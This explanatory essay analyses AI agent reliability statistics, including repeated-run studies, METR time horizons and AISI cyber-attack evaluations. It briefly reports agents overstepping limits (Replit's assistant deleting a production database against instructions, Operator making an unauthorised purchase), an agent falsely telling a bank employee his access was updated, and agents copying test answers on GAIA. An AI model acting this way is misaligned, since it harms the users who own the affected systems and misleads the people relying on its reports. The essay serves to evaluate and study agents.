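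Pay affects how long people keep trying a task. Chollet and colleagues paid ARC-AGI-2 participants $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. A participant trying to earn as much as possible would skip puzzles that looked slow to solve, an incentive that agents don't have. The 60% average may therefore be lower than the same people would have scored with a fixed set of puzzles and plenty of time.

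Access to tools can favour either the people or the AI agents. In one group of METR's eight-hour tasks, the people could use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues note may have raised the human scores. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) counts only moves that affect the game, so a model's reasoning steps and internal retries do not count. People's thinking between moves does not count either, but they are limited to a 90-minute session and have no computer to test their ideas.

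The number of attempts is easier to equalise. ARC Prize allowed people and AI systems two guesses per task on ARC-AGI-2. In Vending-Bench, each model had five runs and the human had one, so comparing best results would favour the models. Comparing the panel's 100% on ARC-AGI-2 with an agent's score from one run would favour the humans, because the panel had about nine people. A closer comparison would use the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least two of nine runs. It would still be inexact, because nine people differ from each other more than nine runs of one agent do, and one person may see a rule that the others would never find.

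*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, covers several of these problems. It asks evaluators to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. It also asks evaluators to justify using a human score that is neither a mean nor the same kind of summary as the model's score. ARC-AGI-2's panel score would need such a justification. For their baseline, Backlund and Petersson report the number of people, the time and the interface, but not the player's background or how they found the player.

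### The cost of testing more people

The main objection to larger human baselines is their cost. In a post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) calls both building tasks and timing people on them "super expensive". If half of the attempts at an eight-hour task succeed, getting three successes takes about six attempts and up to 48 hours of skilled work. Doing this for all 31 of METR's long tasks would take up to 1,488 hours (derived), more than half the human time used in the whole original study.

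METR replies that its main result doesn't need precise human times. Its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so an error of 25% or even 100% in some of the times hardly changes the estimate of how fast AI agents are improving. When the researchers added random errors to the human times, the trend barely changed. The post also mentions a colleague's worry that a consistent error in the long tasks, most of which lack measured times, could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. METR's argument also applies only to trends, because errors can't average out across many tasks when the question is whether an agent matches people on one particular task.

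Testing several people on a single simulation can cost little compared with the agent runs. The Vending-Bench player covered 67 simulated days in five hours, so a full year at that pace would take about 27 hours. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, three people would cost about $4,080, almost the same as five runs of Vending-Bench 2 with GPT-6 Astra (all derived). People might need longer on Vending-Bench 2 because it is harder. But every new model requires new paid runs, while the same human results can be used for all 63 models on the leaderboard as long as the simulation stays the same.

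Shorter tasks make it affordable to test large groups of people. ARC Prize put the cost of its human tests at $17 per task, mostly from the fee for showing up. Where a human test isn't feasible, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks the evaluator to explain why and to give another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement. The $63,000 for Vending-Bench 2 is such a reference point, and "estimated earnings of a good strategy" would describe it more accurately than "human baseline".

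## What repeated-run experiments have found

In the largest repeated-run experiments, a run succeeds if it passes the task's own checks, regardless of how well a person would do. These experiments therefore measure how dependably agents do a job, but not how agents compare with people. Their results conflict on whether agents are becoming more dependable, partly because "dependable" means different things in different experiments.

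### From eight runs to twenty

Yao and colleagues established this kind of experiment in 2024 with τ-bench. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but succeeded in all eight runs on fewer than 25%. If every task had been equally difficult, the second figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸, derived). So GPT-4o often failed at tasks it was able to complete, but it completed some easy tasks nearly every time.

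GPT-4o is now several generations old. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment of the same kind, with 18 models and 20 runs of each task. Its task set, Thinkingbox, contains 507 simulated business tasks at five fictional companies: an electronics shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, a digital bank and a consultancy. An agent might have to refund part of an order, change a hotel booking or give an employee access to a client's files.

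As in τ-bench, a language model plays the customer or employee, so the 20 conversations about one task differ. This model, GPT-5.4-mini, starts with a fixed request and reveals other facts only when the agent asks for them. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the company's database, and at the end the software compares the database with the expected result. A run fails if any record is wrong, missing or extra. For 30 of the tasks, a model also checks the agent's final message.

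In one failed run at the bank, a newly promoted employee asked for write access to an administration panel. The agent saw that he had read-only access and tried to grant him write access. The system returned an error because he already had access to the panel, but the agent told him it had updated his access. Under the bank's policy, the agent should have filed a new access request.

Someone reading only the conversation would probably have counted that run as a success. In 81% of the 79,853 failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent issued at least one command to change a record and then ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last response from the company's systems also contained no error. Less strict grading could therefore have produced much higher reliability scores for the same runs.

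### Similar averages, different agents

The table divides the 507 tasks into those an agent never solved in 20 runs, those it solved in some runs, and those it solved every time.

| Model | Average success rate | Never solved | Sometimes solved (derived) | Solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 67 | 358 | 82 |
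| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 77 | 386 | 44 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4.7% | 378 | 129 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded about equally often. But Kimi K3 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 80% of the tasks, compared with 25% for Astra (both figures are derived). Kimi K3 is therefore close to the extreme agent in the earlier arithmetic that had even odds on every task, and Astra is close to the one that got the same result every time.

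If a task counts as solved after one success in 20 runs, Kimi K3 ranks first, with 93.9%, and Astra ranks eleventh, with 71.0%. Astra ranks fifth on average success, although its 95% interval of 54% to 62% includes the scores of the models ranked third, fourth and sixth. It ranks second on tasks solved in all 20 runs, with 231 to Kimi K3's 68, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The ten-task difference between Astra and Opus 5 on this measure is too small to show which is really ahead.

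Because of this difference, trying again after a failure will often help with Kimi K3, while a failure by Astra usually means that the task is beyond it. About 70% of Astra's failed runs were on tasks it never solved, against 14% of Kimi K3's (derived). A success by Astra is also better evidence that it will succeed again, since 78% of its successful runs were on tasks it solved every time, against 23% of Kimi K3's (derived).

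Most of the 147 tasks that Astra never solved are not broken. Kimi K3 failed only 31 tasks in every one of its 20 runs, so it must have solved at least 116 of those 147 in one or more runs (derived). Astra seems to make the same mistake every time on tasks that a less consistent agent sometimes gets right.

Mistral Large 3 was as consistent as Astra but far less reliable. Each model had the same result in all 20 runs on 378 tasks (derived). Astra succeeded on 231 of those tasks and Mistral Large 3 on none.

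### Two values for the same 20 runs

GPT-5.2 solved 44 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs, a pass^20 of 8.7%. If its chance of success on every task had equaled its average of 46.3%, the chance of 20 successes on any given task would have been about one in five million (derived), and it would almost certainly not have solved any task in all 20 runs. Its success probability on those 44 tasks must therefore be close to 1. A high pass^20 mostly reflects how many tasks are easy for an agent, and is a poor measure of its consistency on hard ones.

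Li and colleagues report GPT-5.2's pass^20 as 11.75% rather than 8.7% because they use the plug-in estimate. Under this method, a task solved in 19 of 20 runs counts as 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a task, and one solved in 18 runs counts as 12% (both derived). They chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with even one failure, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. Grok 4.3, for example, failed every task at least once, so its unbiased estimate is zero, but its plug-in estimate is 0.72%.

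That is a sensible reason for comparing weak models. But a reader who sees "pass^20" will probably take it to mean the share of tasks an agent solved 20 times out of 20, and the plug-in figures are always at least that high:

| Model | Published pass^20 | Tasks solved in all 20 runs (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.9% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 25.2% |
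| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 16.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.6% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 8.7% |

The two columns are the same for Opus 5, so its published figure is apparently a plain count, unlike the others. GPT-5.4 has two published values, 25.25% in the paper's abstract (the plain count) and 30.62% in the results table. An earlier version of that table also had 25.25%. The counts are better to quote because they don't depend on the version or the formula.

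The simulated user may account for some of the inconsistency. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of its messages for claims that neither its instructions nor the conversation supported. The checkers flagged 6.3% of the messages, and about one conversation in ten contained at least one flagged message. The rate was 1.7% in conversations with Opus 5, 10.4% with GPT-5.4 and 23.9% with GPT-5.2. If the simulated user makes up a fact in one run but not in the next, the agent can fail because of the user's error rather than its own. These rates are uncertain because human reviewers, who checked a sample of 120 messages, agreed with the checkers much less often on flagged messages than on clean ones.

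### Coding agents from one pass to the next

Few evaluators can afford to run every task 20 times. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that most papers on coding agents report the share of tasks solved in a single pass. Their own 60,000 runs show how much that share depends on luck. They ran 500 tasks ten times each with all twelve combinations of three models, two agent frameworks and two temperature settings.

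The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B in one frame solved 23.9% of the tasks on average, but its passes ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. At temperature 0, they ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Setting the temperature to 0 never made the passes more alike, and in the other frame it raised Qwen's standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

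The gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of passes, so the standard deviation, which was often around 1.5 points, is a fairer measure. If two identical agents with that standard deviation were each given one pass, their scores would differ by two points or more about 35% of the time, and by three points or more about 16% of the time (derived). Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be due entirely to chance.

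These scores are averages over 500 tasks, so most of the luck cancels out. The score from a single run of a vending simulation depends much more on luck.

The gap between peak performance and consistency also varied between agents in the study. Devstral 2, a larger coding model from the French company Mistral, solved 63.5% of the tasks on average in the minimal frame. Over five runs, it solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time. By a rough estimate, it had mixed results on 27% of the tasks (derived), compared with the 37% calculated earlier for DeepSWE-preview, which averaged 34.4% in its own training software.

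Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that stronger models find solutions more consistently. That fits these two agents, and it has to be true close to a perfect score, where there is little room for failure, but it isn't a general rule. In Thinkingbox, Astra's average was seven points below GPT-5.4's, but the number of tasks Astra solved in all 20 runs was 80% higher (derived).

### The Princeton measures

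Rabanser, Kapoor and their colleagues at Princeton University try to measure reliability separately from ability, instead of counting successes. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 research and tool-use tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The original τ-bench had 50 airline tasks, but 24 contained errors such as wrong answers in the grading key. Each agent ran every task five times.

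Their main measure of repeatability is outcome consistency. For one task it is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded, and an agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task can have only three values:

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

The measure is meant to be independent of accuracy, so its formula treats success and failure alike. An agent that fails every run of every task therefore gets a perfect score of 1.

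The first version of the study calculated this measure incorrectly. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that presents the results, the old formula divided one kind of variance by another that was always smaller when results were mixed. This made the score negative, and the software replaced it with zero, whether the agent had succeeded in four runs out of five or in three. Readers outside the project noticed the error, and the published paper uses the new formula.

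With few runs, the new formula still overstates agents' consistency. An agent with a success probability of 0.5 is as inconsistent as possible, so its score should be 0. But if each experiment has five runs, the agent will get the same result every time in 6% of experiments, a four-to-one split in 31%, and a three-to-two split in 63%. Its average score is therefore 0.0625 × 1 + 0.3125 × 0.36 + 0.625 × 0.04 = 0.2 (derived).

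More generally, if C is the true consistency, the average score from K runs is C + (1 − C)/K. For five runs, a better estimate of C is (5 × score − 1)/4, which turns a score of 0.83 into 0.79 and a score of 0.55 into 0.44 (all derived). The Princeton team writes that it wants to describe the runs it observed, not an underlying population, and its formula is correct for that purpose. The correction also doesn't change the order of the agents, because all of them had five runs. It matters when comparing these scores with results from 20 runs, which are inflated by only a quarter as much.

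The other measures of consistency concern how an agent works. One compares the mix of actions in different runs, such as the share of web searches, and another compares their order. Agents were better at repeating the mix than the order. A third measures how much cost, time and other resources vary from run to run, which matters to an office paying for each run even if every run succeeds. Scores for this measure on the tracker range from 0.68 to 0.81, meaning that resource use typically varies by roughly 20% to 40% of the mean (derived).

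Rabanser and colleagues also test whether an agent can tell when it has failed, by having it rate its confidence after each run. One measure is whether confidence matches the success rate, so that runs rated at 80% succeed 80% of the time. Recent models have clearly improved on this. Another is how often a successful run gets a higher rating than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Progress on this measure has been uneven. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 80% of the time but scores only 0.54, so its confidence ratings barely help identify the failed runs.

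A language model measures safety by looking for broken rules and rating the harm. The newest models break fewer rules, and most of the violations are mild. Wrong charges and refunds are the most common problem. Safety isn't part of the overall reliability score, because an average could hide a rare but disastrous failure.

### Rephrased requests and broken tools

Ordinary repeated runs start with the same request each time, so an agent that passes 20 of them may still fail when a customer words the request differently. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o write five reworded versions of each task ("cancel my subscription" might become "end my plan"). In separate tests, they made tools fail with a probability of 20% and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields.

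The score in each test is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 when tools failed (derived). Scores for rephrased requests were lower and more varied, from 0.76 to 0.96. The agent with the highest overall reliability kept all of its accuracy when tools failed but only about 84% when requests were rephrased.

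Surprisingly, rewording a request does more harm than a tool failure. This may be because a broken tool returns an error message that prompts the agent to try again, while nothing alerts it to a request it has misunderstood. The faults were also fairly simple, and Rabanser and colleagues note that they cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

In repeated-run studies, pass^k measured with a fixed request therefore probably overstates how reliable agents are in ordinary use. Thinkingbox varies the conversation but not the opening message, so it has some of the same weakness.

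### Does consistency really lag behind accuracy?

The Princeton study is best known for finding that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. After adding newer models to the tracker, Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

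The tracker's own figures suggest a more complicated picture for outcome consistency:

| Agent's accuracy | Number of agents | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 28% to 71% | 10 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| 75% to 80% | 4 | 0.81 to 0.87 |

In a grouping derived from the results, consistency is high for the weakest agent, lower for those in the middle and highest for the most accurate. This pattern is expected mathematically, because results can vary most when the probability of success is near 0.5. A model that improves from 20% to 50% may become less consistent because it now sometimes succeeds at tasks it used to fail every time. If it then improves to 80%, its consistency will tend to rise again.

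Outcome consistency therefore depends partly on accuracy. An agent with an average accuracy of *a* can't have a true consistency below (2a − 1)², which is 0 at an accuracy of 50%, 0.36 at 80% and 0.64 at 90% (derived). Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect. Two agents with the same accuracy can still differ greatly in consistency, as Astra and Kimi K3 do.

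They found that small models are often as consistent as large ones, or more so, and suggest that large models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. That may be true, but by the same arithmetic, a small model can also earn a high consistency score by failing the same tasks every time.

It might also explain why, for most agents, consistency on GAIA either rose or fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest, when the researchers had expected tasks of medium difficulty to produce the most varied results. Each agent's success rate may have covered only part of the range from near-certain success to near-certain failure. A strong agent might succeed almost every time on easy tasks and about half the time on hard ones, and so become less consistent. A weak agent might succeed about half the time on easy tasks and almost never on hard ones, and so become more consistent.

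The overall reliability score has further problems as a measure of progress. It is the average of consistency, robustness and the quality of the agent's confidence ratings, and outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it (derived). Robustness makes up a third, but most agents already score above 0.9 on it and have little room to improve. Even the weakest agent on the tracker, with an accuracy of 16.7%, has a reliability score of 0.69.

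The agent with the highest reliability scores 58 percentage points higher than that agent on accuracy, but only 0.18 higher on reliability. The two gains are much closer when measured as a share of the distance from the lower score to a perfect score, at 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability (derived).

Two features of the experiment could also hide progress. First, Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't have that setting. Many of the newer models therefore used random sampling while the older ones didn't. The effect may be small, since the coding agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested were no more consistent at temperature 0. Second, the airline test has only 26 tasks, so the standard error of an agent's outcome consistency can be as large as 0.09 (derived), which is larger than many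 of the differences between agents.

In an early version of the GAIA experiment, agents could find the correct answers in a file in their working folder and in copies of the test published on other websites. Some agents went straight to those copies. An agent that looks up the answer in three runs and works it out in the other two will seem inconsistent for reasons unrelated to its ability. The Princeton team blocked access to these answers before publishing the final results.

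### Newer models in the 20-run data

The Princeton tracker includes neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Opus 5. Thinkingbox tested both, along with several of their predecessors and two pairs of open models:

| Model | Average success rate | Solved in all 20 runs (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% |
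| Kimi K2.6 | 37.7% | 3.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 7.5% |

In all three families, the share of tasks solved on every attempt is far higher for the newest model than for the oldest. Whether reliability is catching up with accuracy depends on whether the gains are measured in percentage points or in relative terms. Between the two Kimi models, the average success rate rose by 20 percentage points, while the share of tasks solved on every attempt rose by only 10. In relative terms, the average grew by half and the share solved on every attempt more than quadrupled (derived).

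OpenAI's models don't improve steadily. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower average success rate than GPT-5.4 and solved a smaller share of tasks every time. Astra's average was lower still, but its share of tasks solved every time was nearly three times Sol's. Astra never solved 147 tasks, compared with 67 for Sol and 45 for GPT-5.4. Because both its successes and its failures are more predictable, Astra suits a company that can test its tasks in advance and give the agent only those it passes. A company that has to accept whatever its customers ask for would get more successes from GPT-5.4.

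Opus 5 has a similar pattern, with the same result in all 20 runs on 68% of the tasks. Astra was this consistent on 75% of tasks, and the other strong models in the first Thinkingbox table on 20% to 34% (all figures derived). These results could mean that the best models are starting to become steadier. However, they come from one set of tasks and one simulated user, and Kimi K3, also a strong recent model, is still very erratic.

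Success rates also varied with the type of work. Kimi K3 succeeded in 82% of its runs at the electronics shop, the best result of any model there, but in only 41% at the bank. Opus 5 succeeded in 81% at the shop but only 50% on hotel bookings, where GPT-5.4 reached 68%. An evaluator who tested only the shop tasks would have ranked these agents differently from one who tested only hotel bookings, even with 20 runs of each.

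On balance, the evidence suggests that agents now succeed every time on many more tasks than they did a year or two ago, mainly because more tasks have become easy for them. There is less evidence that they have become steadier on tasks at the edge of their ability. Testing that would require comparing old and new models on tasks where they have the same success rate, to see whether the new models' results vary less in other ways, such as the size of a profit or the severity of a mistake. Pass-or-fail results can't show this, because when runs are independent, the spread of those results on a task depends only on the success probability.

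## When one success matters and when every run counts

The choice between an erratic agent like Kimi K3 and a steadier one like GPT-6 Astra depends on how much harm a failed run does and whether anyone can tell that it failed. Someone who can easily discard bad attempts can get good work from an agent that succeeds only occasionally. But when a bank lets an agent change its customers' accounts, every run affects those accounts, including the failed ones.

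### Showing that something is possible

Safety testers often want to know whether an agent can do something at all, and one success is strong evidence that it can. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that an agent has to take over in 32 steps, an attack it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

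The averages alone don't show that a model could now carry out the whole attack. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps (derived), so most of its attempts were only a little better than a typical one by Opus 4.6.

Three successes in ten attempts give an exact 95% interval of 7% to 65% for the success probability *p*. That interval is very wide, but the uncertainty matters little when the concern is misuse, because someone misusing an agent can try again. If *p* is 30%, five attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. Even if *p* is 7%, ten attempts have about a 50% chance (both figures derived).

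This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, as in the simulation. AISI notes that its network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. In a defended network, a failed attempt could expose the attacker. If *p* is 0.3 and the defenders notice half of the failed attempts and lock the attacker out, an attacker who keeps trying succeeds in 46% of cases (derived). With unlimited unnoticed attempts, success would be almost certain. AISI limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker can already access.

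Failures are weaker evidence than successes, partly because an agent might have succeeded with a higher token limit. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. The model never finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes first. The warning was justified, since a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026.

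The newer version also finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. The exact interval is 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier one. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would split nine successes at least this unevenly between two sets of ten attempts 37% of the time (derived), so this difference alone is not statistically significant. An 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60% would require about 40 attempts per version (derived). The successes on Cooling Tower are separate evidence that the newer version is better.

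A single success also gives developers something to train on. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the gap between a model's average success rate and its pass@k reflects solutions it can find but doesn't find consistently, and that further training can make those solutions more common. They add that pass@k neither predicts nor limits the model's performance after training.

### Retrying until a result passes

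Ordinary users can benefit from retries as well, if they can recognise a good result. A checker is anything that accepts or rejects a finished run, such as an automatic test, another model or a person. Suppose it accepts right results with probability s and wrong results with probability f. The share of accepted results that are correct is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the share of all runs that are right and pass the check, and the denominator adds the share that are wrong but pass. With a *p* of 0.3, an *s* of 1 and an *f* of 0.1, 100 runs produce 30 right results, which all pass, and 70 wrong ones, of which seven pass. So 30 of the 37 accepted results are right, or 81%, compared with 30% of all runs. Each accepted result takes an average of 2.7 runs (derived).

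The quality of the checker matters most when the agent is weak:

| Success probability p | Checker accepts 1% of wrong results | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84% | 34% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 99.8% | 98% | 89% |

The table gives the share of accepted results that are correct when the checker accepts every right result (all derived).

On a single task, more retries make it more likely that some result passes, but they don't raise this share. If the user with the 81% checker allows up to five attempts, they have a 73% chance of getting a correct result, a 17% chance of getting a wrong one that passed, and a 10% chance of getting nothing. The agent's pass@5 is 83% (all derived), but a user gets that only with a checker that never makes a mistake.

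Across a mix of tasks, retries can lower the share of accepted results that are correct. Suppose an agent has a *p* of 0.6 on half of its tasks and 0 on the other half. With one attempt at each task, 81% of the accepted results are correct, as before. If the user retries every task until something passes, only 47% are correct (derived), because every impossible task eventually yields a wrong answer that passes. Real agents have such tasks, like the 147 on Thinkingbox that GPT-6 Astra never solved. A user can limit this effect by stopping after a few attempts.

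Assuming that a checker accepts only one wrong result in ten may also be optimistic. On Thinkingbox, a checker that looked only for a changed record, a normal ending and no final error would have accepted 67% of the failed runs. If *p* is 0.3, at most 39% of the results it accepted would be correct (derived), only slightly better than the 30% without a checker.

People are usually better checkers than that, but their time is expensive. If a person needs 20 minutes to judge each attempt at a four-hour job, they spend 67 minutes checking per good result from an agent with a *p* of 0.3. With a *p* of 0.05, checking takes 6 hours 40 minutes per good result, so doing the job themselves would be faster (both derived). Milletarì and Kundu similarly note that an agent's retries of a long task use a lot of time and computing power.

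Some work has no easy check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests of public models. In one test, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers had to score the designs themselves and considered none of them useful, the article reports. It also reports that models are stronger at coding than at tasks that need judgement. Retries therefore help most with work that agents already do best.

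### When a bad run can't be undone

Retrying only works if the user can discard a rejected run. An agent on a live system may have deleted files, spent money or emailed a customer before any checker sees the result, and a successful second attempt doesn't undo those actions. Rabanser and colleagues give two real cases. Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase.

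Retries also increase the risk of lasting damage. An agent with a *p* of 0.3 needs 3.3 runs on average to succeed. If each run has a 1% chance of doing lasting damage, the risk per finished job is about 3% (derived). One remedy is to let the agent work on a copy of the system and apply its changes only after someone has checked them. One success is then enough again, because failed runs affect only the copy.

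In unsupervised use, every run counts because nobody checks the agent's actions in time. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one run per thousand. Over ten thousand runs, it would be expected to commit ten harmful acts, with about a one in 22,000 chance of committing none. An evaluator who tests it 100 times would have a 90% chance of seeing no harm (all figures calculated from the assumed rate). A company could therefore test an agent quite carefully, find nothing wrong and still have several incidents in the first month of use.

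Testing can't easily close this gap. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a thousand includes a harmful act, a tester needs 2,995 runs without one. At the $810 that GPT-6 Astra costs for one simulated year on Vending-Bench 2, those runs would cost about $2.4 million (both derived). The claim would hold only for conditions like those in the test.

Engineers in other fields face much stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that through flight testing alone would take a single aircraft about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years (derived). Safety engineers also have to reason about how a system can fail. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways in which a reactor could go wrong. An agent's owner can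 do a modest version of this by listing the worst things the agent could do, such as deleting a database, and removing the permissions that make them possible in any run.

A safety score doesn't remove the need for such a list. Rabanser and colleagues calculate theirs by multiplying how often an agent breaks rules by how severe the violations are, then subtracting the product from 1. Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% (derived). Most owners would much prefer the second agent. Because the score is an average, it can obscure the kind of rare disaster that led the researchers to leave safety out of their overall figure.

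Some unsupervised work doesn't need consistency, because gains and losses add up across runs. In the invented example of the erratic and steady shop agents, the owner of one shop who needs $500 for rent should choose the steady agent, which makes that much in 90% of its runs, compared with 20% for the erratic one. The owner of a thousand shops would expect $600,000 from the erratic agent and $486,000 from the steady one, and chance would almost never reverse that order (derived). This is the best case for judging agents by their average, but it depends on the shops being independent, and a thousand copies of one model may all be cheated by the same dishonest supplier.

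### METR's 50% and 80% horizons

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known attempt to build a success rate into a headline figure. METR gives an agent six runs at each task and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a skilled person needs for the task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons are measured in the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent spends working.

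| Model | Task set | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Newer | At least 16 hours | About 3 to 4 hours |

The 80% figure for Mythos Preview is approximate. Naam puts it at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a range of 3 to 4 hours for recent models. The 50% figure is a lower limit, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

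The 80% horizon describes success across all tasks of a given length, so it mixes differences between tasks with differences between runs. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes therefore doesn't imply that it would succeed in four out of five runs of any 27-minute task. An agent that always solved four fifths of the 27-minute tasks and never solved the rest would have the same 80% horizon as one with a *p* of 0.8 on every task.

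METR says the truth lies between these extremes, using GPT-5 as an example. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If *p* is 1, 0 and 0.5 in these three groups, GPT-5 has an 83% chance of succeeding again on a task in this range after one success. If *p* were 0.5 on every task, the chance would be 50% (both derived). Six runs per task can't identify the groups exactly, since a task with a *p* of 0.9 has a 53% chance of six successes (derived).

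Higher thresholds would be more useful to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but they are hard to measure. Opus 4.5's success rate falls from 80% to 50% as tasks become 10.7 times longer. Extending the same curve to shorter tasks gives a 95% horizon of just under two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds (all derived). The seven-second figure is not a reliable estimate. METR says it doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, all very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred had a faulty grader that rejected every answer, even a perfect agent would succeed only 99% of the time.

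The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also hard to interpret. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a forum comment on Opus 4.5's results, argues that the results could be due to chance and are weak evidence that the gap is widening. Metavert concludes that the gap isn't closing either, because METR's trends for the two horizons are similar. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get more difficult for AI as the time humans need for them rises from 2 to 30 minutes. A small change in an agent's success rate can therefore move an 80% horizon in that range, such as Opus 4.5's 27 minutes, by many minutes.

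Long horizons are hard to estimate because there are too few hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval partly to the use of guessed human times for long tasks and partly to the best models now solving most of the tasks.

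AISI has the same problem with its own horizons for cyber tasks, though it describes them carefully. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the tasks in AISI's set. Only six tasks in that set take eight hours or more, the longest taking 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Yet it finished the 20-hour network attack in only six of ten attempts at best, even with a far larger token limit. The extra length may explain some of this, but the attack also requires the agent to link dozens of steps across several machines.

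Success in real work varies even more with the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. By type of work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models. An 80% horizon averaged over these types of work would be a poor guide to how agents perform on any one of them.

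METR's tasks are also more forgiving than much real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of the differences, which includes automatic scoring and few tasks that tightly limit resources or punish mistakes. An agent could therefore have a long 80% horizon and still be unsafe to leave alone with a live database, where the 20% of runs that fail might do damage.

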